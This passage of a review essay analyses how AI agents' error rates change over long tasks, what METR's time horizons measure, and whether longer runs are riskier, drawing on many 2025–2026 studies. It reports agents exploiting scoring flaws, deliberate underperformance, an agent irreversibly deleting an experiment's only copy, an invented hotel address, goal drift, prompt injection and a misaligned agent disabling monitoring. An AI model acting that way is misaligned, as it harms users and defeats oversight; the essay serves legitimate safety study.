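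Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes within a task. In the invented mixture, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 42%, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao shows that the two chances match whenever the hazard rate within each task is constant and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard rate falls within a task, the matching task is more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long. Zhao applied this method to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. The results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data, but for the newer data the answer depended on which tasks and runs Zhao included. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest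 models showed a clear rise.

Even this method assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The small model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times each, at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when tested at lengths of 48 and 96 steps. The main reason appears to be that longer tasks had longer lists of numbers to read. When Zhao set the last 24 steps as a separate task and supplied the correct starting value, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short task.

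The experiment covers two modest models and no real agent work, but it separates two things that the compounding formula does not distinguish. A long task can fail more often because it has more steps, or because its length makes every step harder, including the first. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which analysed 23,392 runs by ten models, found signs that length makes steps harder. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, a steeper drop than the formula predicts for most of the models. The paper's explanation, that agents persist in an error once they have made it, cannot account for the steeper drop, because the formula already treats the first error as fatal. The early failure rate of the model DeepSeek V3 rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones, which fits better with long tasks being harder from the start. Average success also stopped falling between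 long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), which is hard to reconcile with a risk that grows at every step.

### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

Seeing what happens within a run requires examining its steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. After that mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of cases, and in 38.5% it never noticed that anything had gone wrong.

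Errors were far from independent. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors lead to more errors. That is probably right, but their figures pool many runs, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can mislead here too. If an agent is very bad at some tasks and good at others, wrong steps will follow wrong steps even when none of them causes the next.

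Sinha and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inserting the errors themselves. In their task, a model receives a list that assigns numbers to many five-letter words. Each turn, it is given a word and must add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models handled long records better,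 but not records full of errors.

For these models, the hazard rate rises during a run, so the formula with a constant p underestimates the chance of failure. But the effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer. They did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason. The rise therefore depends on the model and on how much of the record is in its context, and developers can change both.

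Recovery depends just as much on the agent's environment. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because nothing in their environment confirmed whether a repair had worked. A software run averages 28 steps, and with a 3.0% chance of a mistake at each step, it has roughly a 43% chance of containing none. If 72% of the runs with a mistake recover, overall success is about 84%. Computer-use runs are only slightly longer, at 33 steps, but with a 5.3% chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of making none is roughly 17%, and recovery raises success only to about 32%.

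*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme demonstration of error correction. Its system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. Earlier models went wrong after a few hundred at most. Meyerson and colleagues called a small model separately for each move and showed it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to share the same error.

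If p is again the error rate for a single answer, k is the required lead in votes, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the chance of getting all n steps right becomes

P(success) = [1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ]⁻ⁿ

Meyerson and colleagues observed an error rate of roughly one in a thousand moves. At that rate, the chance of making a million moves without an error is less than one in 10⁴³⁴ if there is no voting. If a move is accepted only once it leads by three votes, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and the chance of a flawless run rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

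The method has demanding conditions. The researchers put a correct strategy in the prompt, every move had one right answer, and the position of the disks contained everything the model needed to know. Voting fails if most of the votes share a mistake, and an agent that has misunderstood what its user wants would probably misunderstand it in all three votes. But because the votes take place before each move, the method can prevent errors that nobody could undo afterwards. With this method, a chain of a million actions was less likely to fail than most chains of a few hundred.

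Any link between length and failure also needs careful interpretation because failure can make a run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated errors can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account after him, sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A plot of failure against length would include this as a long run that failed, even though the agent made its fatal mistakes before it took most of those actions.

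That order of events may be common. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They told Claude to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favours early answers, and a sample of failures cannot show how often early steps go wrong. But if most fatal errors do occur early, a cap on length would stop many failing runs only after the fatal error had occurred.

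### Failed tasks and harmful ones

These curves and formulas describe whether an agent completes its task. They cannot be assumed to measure danger as well, because failure and harm often do not go together. A model that misplaces a disk in the Towers of Hanoi fails without hurting anyone, as does an agent that gives up on a programming exercise. Most of the failures in METR's data are also harmless.

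Runs that complete the task but cause harm are more worrying. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the build and received a passing score, so the statistics on task success count the run as a success. The researchers' safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs scored as solved. None of these actions were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible.

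Harm needs a separate error rate, q, which is the chance that an action does harm. If q is constant and independent from step to step, the chance that a run of n actions does some harm is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which has the same form as the compounding formula and grows with every step. The assumption that the agent never recovers is also more reasonable for irreversible harm than for task failure. An agent can repair a broken build and still pass, but it can't restore the only copy of an experiment after deleting it. The assumption that q is constant is weaker, because reading a file and erasing a disk differ enormously in their chance of doing harm. Fifty further actions may therefore add almost nothing to the risk or account for nearly all of it.

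A lower p doesn't guarantee a lower q either. If any task error ends a 1,000-step run, an agent that errs once in a hundred steps will take about 100 actions on average before it stops, and one that errs once in a thousand will take about 632. If each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing harm, the first agent does harm in about 1% of its runs and the second in about 6%. Real agents often carry on after an error, as the one waiting for its colleague did, which narrows the gap. But an agent that is better at finishing tasks will also get further into them, and it will do more harm per run than the agent it replaced unless the improvement also makes it less likely to take harmful actions.

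## What does a time horizon measure, and what does it say about danger?

METR's time horizon measures success, but people also cite it when they discuss danger. METR itself prioritizes measuring models when someone will use the result to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Whether a time horizon can support conclusions about risk depends on how METR measures it.

### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day. Each has written instructions and a way to score the result automatically.

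METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do them as quickly as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a human task time of two hours rather than two and a half.

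Next, METR chooses a harness for the model after trials on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Some agents pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Software and human reviewers look for these runs, and METR corrects the scores where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

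ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human task time, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more able agent has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. Going from one hour to two therefore lowers the log-odds by as much as going from 10 hours to 20. The equation is the log-logistic curve from the previous section in another notation. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the shorter task time at which the odds of success are four to one.

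GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed these figures from METR's report in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve through those two points gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 39% chance on a four-hour one.

The curve is a convenient summary of test results and is not based on a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to mathematical puzzles and obtained much the same ranking of models after replacing the logistic curve with an exponential one. It describes horizons as benchmark-specific summaries because they depend on who was timed and on the kind of task.

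The formula for the time horizon contains neither the agent's number of actions nor its running time, so METR warns against reading the horizon as a length of run. That mistake is easy to make because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, suggested that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step. METR also points out that its human times are those of somebody new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

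### Why the early-2026 tests ran out at 16 hours

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tests in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When METR measured 14 of the models again, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

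The models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance, and to a lesser extent to new software for running the tests. The old and new sets share 155 tasks, as Zhao notes, so replacing only part of a test can change a model's horizon by half.

Even the enlarged set was soon too easy. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. They are unreliable because when an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data, and METR has to find it by extending the curve.

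Small differences in success rate can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two results reaches 50% at about 30 hours. If the agent's success rate on the eight-hour tasks were 75%, the estimate would rise to 64 hours, and if it were 65%, the estimate would fall to 18 hours. In a set of 31 tasks, a difference of five percentage points amounts to only one or two tasks.

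METR had also timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the other 26. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the specific number literally. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its trend.

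### A working week, with weaker judgment

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research. The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original chart's seven-month doubling rate.

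The models did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America connects these results with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to see, as in choosing a research direction.

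A time horizon of a working week applies to work with a checkable result, which a plan to do harm may or may not have. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once whether it worked, but an agent trying to win the trust of a company's staff over several months gets slow and ambiguous feedback.

### Hours and difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for an AI, and that each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In METR's version, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, while Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve.

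The line relating task length to difficulty turned out to be nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes them two or three minutes. Outside that range the line is close to straight. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold and METR's chart shows equal jumps. On held-out tasks, the bent line predicted success better than a straight one. The corrections mostly affect estimates for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and hardly change those for the strongest models.

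Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of the models' abilities without converting them into hours, and after rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. This supports the ranking of models more than it supports the hours, because the chart seems to track general ability at software tasks more closely than how long humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than the ones they analysed, which take up to 30 hours. That caution applies to the working week in METR's new results.

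The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. For the rest, dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longest are more likely to give up. Using people new to the project makes tasks look longer, and nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

METR also scores its tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of real work, which a tidy test leaves out, each task has. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 and none has more than eight. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. In other fields, the link between how long a task takes a human and whether an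 agent succeeds can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own tests on understanding videos as an example.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have recently released figures on how their own staff use agents, and the horizons are far shorter than METR's chart would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares them with a projection from that chart. The projected horizon for the best models of September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, at 80% success. The gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold when Naam compares each company's figure with a projection for the same model.

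These gaps are large, but they compare measurements of different things. Naam's benchmark figures are conversions into METR's hours from an index that combines many tests. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If that figure and the 12 minutes describe the same kind of work, a curve like METR's through both would reach 50% at a little over two hours. That is still only about a twentieth of a 40-hour week, but a developer would draw very different conclusions from the same data depending on whether they used the two-hour or the 12-minute figure.

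Differences in the tasks and in how their length was determined explain some of the remaining gap. METR's set consists mostly of tasks that somebody has completed under test conditions, whereas a researcher may give an agent a problem that has no solution, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. The hours in company data are estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. Help from staff, however, presumably raised the success rates in the company data and so narrowed the gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, from data for January to July, that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks expected to take four to eight hours.

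OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still have a short internal horizon, because doing some multi-day tasks under direction is a much weaker condition than doing half of them alone. The weaker condition may well be the relevant one for judging danger, since a person who wants to misuse an agent can also direct it.

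### The argument from inability

If an agent cannot do something, it will not do it, whatever it or its user wants. Developers and evaluators have relied on this thought to argue that their models are safe. Spelled out for time horizons, the argument needs four premises:

1. The catastrophe in question, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and surviving on its own, would require a project that takes skilled people weeks or months.
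2. The agent's horizon is so much shorter that its chance of completing such a project is negligible.
3. The agent did its best in the tests.
4. The tasks in the project are no easier for the agent than test tasks of the same length.

METR assessed GPT-5 for the risk of catastrophic loss of control before its release in 2025. The model's 50% horizon of a little over two hours was far below the length of any such project, so the second premise seemed to hold. But the horizon alone could not establish this, because a model that deliberately did badly would also have a short one. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the group therefore had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. The same check caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident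 that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a much newer model, also includes a section on deliberate underperformance and on whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

Evaluators still rely on the argument that limited capabilities keep risk low. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right about the reason, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the safeguards or training improve too.

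Time horizons may grow quickly. If they double every 3.6 months, a model whose horizon is a tenth of what a dangerous project requires will have a successor with the full horizon in 12 months. If they doubled every seven months, this would take nearly two years. Forecasts have not reliably shown how much of that gap is left. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, and by November the best models had horizons of about a working week.

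The fourth premise can fail in either direction. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a one-week horizon on software could have a horizon of an hour, or of several months, on other work. Harmful projects are just as varied. Finding a flaw in a program closely resembles METR's tests, because the goal is clear and success is easy to check. The models' weaker judgment should offer some protection against projects that resemble the tests less closely, such as running a criminal business or keeping a secret from the model's developer for months. It would offer less protection if a human criminal supplied the judgment and left the agent only the technical work.

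### Low odds and many tries

Another weakness of the second premise is that a 50% horizon shows where an agent succeeds half the time, while someone who wants to cause harm may accept much worse odds. On METR's curve, GPT-5 would succeed 10% of the time at tasks of about 34 hours. A Weibull curve fitted through the same two points gives about 14 hours. Both figures are rough, since METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more when it tested the model, but they are many times GPT-5's published 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

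A 10% chance of success is also more useful to someone who can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that 20 in a row fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 18% of the time, and it takes 69 attempts to reach even odds.

Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the groups of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it every time, because it lacks some knowledge it needs or keeps making the same wrong assumption.

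How much this protects people depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an agent can always break into one company in ten and never into the other nine. An attacker who is after one particular company has a 10% chance of success, no matter how often the agent tries. An attacker who will accept any company can send the agent after 20 chosen at random, and has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. So a low success rate protects a specific target well but does little to protect the public as a whole.

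Retrying also requires that failure have few consequences. An attacker can test an agent against a private copy of some software as often as he likes without being noticed. A misaligned agent that tries to disable its developer's monitoring may get only one attempt, because a failure would alert the developer. It needs a high chance of succeeding the first time, so the 80% horizon, or an even stricter one, is a better guide than the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The model's relevant horizon therefore ranges from less than half an hour to more than a day, depending on who is acting and what happens if they fail.

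METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task. This is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it means that attempts to defraud a thousand pensioners also count as a one-hour task if each would take a person an hour. An agent with a one-hour horizon could carry out all of them, and the total harm could be very large even though no single attempt is difficult. A long horizon is necessary only for harms that nobody can divide into short, separate pieces, and a human accomplice can often do the dividing.

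### Harm that takes no skill

The argument from inability does not apply to mistakes, because a harmful mistake need not involve a difficult task. Typing the command to delete a customer database takes a person a few seconds, and even a model with a horizon of a few minutes can issue it by accident. Agents with longer horizons may make such mistakes less often, if the abilities that help them finish a task also help them notice which database they are connected to. But they may still make more mistakes in total if their owners give them more work and more access because they are better. METR's tests can't show which effect is larger, because they record only whether the agent completed the task.

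A time horizon measures capability, and limited capability protects people only from harms that are difficult to cause. For those harms, it has an advantage over chain length because an evaluator can estimate it before anyone deploys the agent. But a time horizon is a property of a model and its harness, so it stays the same wherever they are deployed. The same model in the same harness could spend a night on a programming exercise in an isolated test environment or have access to a company's live customer database.

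## Are longer runs riskier in tests and in everyday use?

Records of actual runs can give more direct evidence of danger than a time horizon does, because they can show whether harm becomes more common as agents take more steps. In the safety test that measured this most directly, unsafe behaviour became somewhat more common when runs could last longer. But the increase was small compared with the differences between models, and few tests separate length from other factors that change with it.

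### The same scenarios with a higher limit

For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 scenarios by hand and had an AI model expand them to 1,072. Each gives an agent a job, some simulated tools and a limit on its authority. In one scenario, the agent handles building permits, and a building is listed in a summary as having passed every inspection but still needs a fire-safety check according to the original records. At each turn, GPT-5.4 plays a user who presses the agent to get on with the job, and the agent responds with one tool call or a final answer. In one run, the agent looked up the records, reported no discrepancy, and closed the permit on its third turn. After each run, GPT-5.4 also reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely.

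In the main experiment, 12 models had at most four turns per scenario and behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. Jia and colleagues then ran each of 180 cases, spread over five models, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten, keeping the model, scenario and instructions the same.

| Type of risk | Cases | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
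| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 14 other types together | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |

Long-horizon instability means an agent becomes unreliable over many steps, for instance by skipping a final check after small errors have accumulated. Objective drift means an agent replaces its goal with another, as when one told to find cheap headsets recommends a premium brand.

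The number of unsafe cases rose from 78 to 89 under the higher limit. If the limit made no difference, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The published p-values imply that 17 cases changed from safe to unsafe and six changed the other way. The long-horizon instability cases include six of the 17 and none of the improvements. Among the other 145 cases, 11 got worse and six got better, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

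The six improvements are odd, because extra turns cannot undo an unsafe action in the first four. They presumably reflect chance differences between separate runs or between verdicts, and some of the deteriorations may too. When people judged a sample of 160 four-turn runs, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with GPT-5.4 78% of the time. The evidence for an effect of length is therefore reasonable for long-horizon instability and weak for everything else. Long-horizon instability covers failures over many steps, so its response to extra steps is unsurprising, and Jia and colleagues had included additional cases of it for that reason.

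The choice of model mattered far more. In the main experiment, where every model had the same four-turn limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of runs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 80%.

### More danger per run, less per turn

An agent has more chances to err in ten turns than in four, so a higher share of unsafe runs doesn't show that the agent becomes more dangerous as it goes on. If the chance of a first unsafe action were the same at every turn, a rate of 43.3% within four turns would mean about 13% per turn, and about 76% of the ten-turn runs would have been unsafe. The actual figure was 49.4%, which corresponds to only about 2% per turn from the fifth turn to the tenth. Even for long-horizon instability, the rate per turn fell from about 22% to about 10%.

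These estimates assume that runs used all their turns, but agents could finish early, so the true rate per later turn was probably higher. The decline also doesn't necessarily mean that agents become safer as a run continues, since a mix of easy and hard scenarios could produce it, as with the hazard rates in METR's data. A cap of four turns instead of ten would have avoided 11 of the 89 unsafe runs, about one in eight, but it would also have removed up to 60% of the turns available for useful work.

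A far lower cap would not have helped much either. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs from all 12 models and found that the first unsafe action came in the first two turns in 54.7% of them, so a two-turn cap would still have let through more than half of these failures. This isn't evidence that failures cluster early, since two turns are half of the four-turn limit.

The test also differs from unattended work because each turn begins with another message pressing the agent to cut corners, which an agent working alone overnight would not receive. Longer runs therefore contained more pressure as well as more actions, and the experiment lengthened the conversation more than the action chain.

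### Longer tasks and attacks from outside

Pressure can also come from outsiders who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents resist this in 60 tasks involving shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as those in AgentDojo, the most realistic earlier test of the same kind. Combining the tasks with different attacks produced 560 test cases.

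Li and colleagues broke down the results by number of steps for one model, GPT-4o without any added defences. The agent completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of the tasks with more than ten steps. The attackers' success rate, however, rose with task length up to around six steps and then declined.

Li and colleagues suggest that attacks may work best at a certain length of context, the text available to the model. A simpler possible explanation is that a longer task helps the attacker by exposing the agent to more outside material, but an agent that loses its way may never reach the planted instruction or may be unable to carry it out. Nobody has tested either explanation on these data.

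The long tasks are disproportionately shopping tasks, which average 9.3 steps, compared with about 6.3 for the other two groups. Shopping tasks also involve more applications and have their own set of attacks, so tasks of different lengths differ in other ways too. With only 60 tasks, a few unusual ones could move the peak. More recent models also resist these attacks much better. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37.8% of the time, while none of four types of attack succeeded more than 5.6% of the time on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues warn that the attacks are weak by the standard of current models, so the low figures do not show that these agents are secure, but they do mean that the peak at six steps is a finding about one model from 2024.

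### Mistakes that surface late

An agent can also go wrong when nobody is pressuring or attacking it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of such runs, averaging 24.0 steps, and 430 of them are unsafe. In one, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels for a traveller. One lookup fails, and the agent reports an invented address and adds that the hotel is directly on the beach. No harm has been done yet, but the traveller may book a room based on this false information.

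The delay makes such errors hard to catch. Wang and colleagues asked models to sort the records into safe and unsafe, and scored them on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.3 on complete synthetic records, against 91.0 for trained people. When the unsafe records stopped just after the first risky action, the best score was 64.4, and the leading models mostly erred by calling unsafe runs safe. (The two sets contain different proportions of safe runs, so the scores are not strictly comparable.)

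When an error is discovered late, a limit on length helps only if it stops the agent before the damage occurs, and neither the step where the error began nor the step where somebody noticed it is enough to tell us that. Suppose the limit is 15 steps. If the agent emailed private notes to the wrong person at step 5 and somebody noticed at step 20, the limit would have changed nothing. But if the agent copied down the wrong bank account at step 5 and made the payment at step 20, the limit would have prevented the loss.

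Wang and colleagues cannot show how often either case arises, or whether real mistakes usually come early, because they produced most of the unsafe records by having a model insert one to three risky steps into safe ones. The records test whether a reviewer can find a mistake, but the positions of the mistakes reflect how the researchers built the records.

### Do agents lose sight of their goals?

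Some researchers worry less about isolated mistakes than about goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. They told an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell the polluting companies and buy clean ones. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 simulated quarters, each involving several tool calls, and measured how much money ended up in the wrong companies.

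All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, hardly drifted after 64 quarters, when the record was more than 90,000 tokens long. The agents drifted more by failing to sell their old holdings than by buying the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether length itself caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. In another version, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, and drift grew with the number of gibberish replies. The agents seemed to be imitating their own earlier behaviour, so a long record increased drift mainly when it contained many examples of the wrong behaviour. The researchers call the evidence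 for this suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models largely resist the simplest form of goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a profit goal and urged them for 30 quarters to care about emissions instead. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to its goal with only minor fluctuations. But when they gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked them to continue it for ten more quarters, several kept drifting. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

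Length did make a difference when a model took over a bad record. In a version with a planned change of goal, Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run either 16 or 32 quarters before the change and ten after it, then handed over to another model. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently recovered completely within ten quarters after the shorter opening phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after the longer one. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what they already held.

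Agents with a good record barely drifted over thirty quarters, while agents continuing from a bad record drifted a lot in ten. Reading what an agent had done so far would therefore be a better way to predict drift than counting its steps. Handing work from a weaker agent to a stronger one may also pass on the weaker agent's errors, even though each has a shorter chain than a single agent doing the whole job.

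### Runs of the same task

Comparing long and short runs of the same task removes the largest confound, the difficulty of the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, came closest to doing this. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different every time. For this they ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its errors into two parts:

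error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent writes a program several times, and each version fails one of four tests. If every version fails the same test, all the error is bias and the incoherence is zero. If each version fails a random test, three quarters of the error is variance, so the incoherence is 75%, even though the average score is the same.

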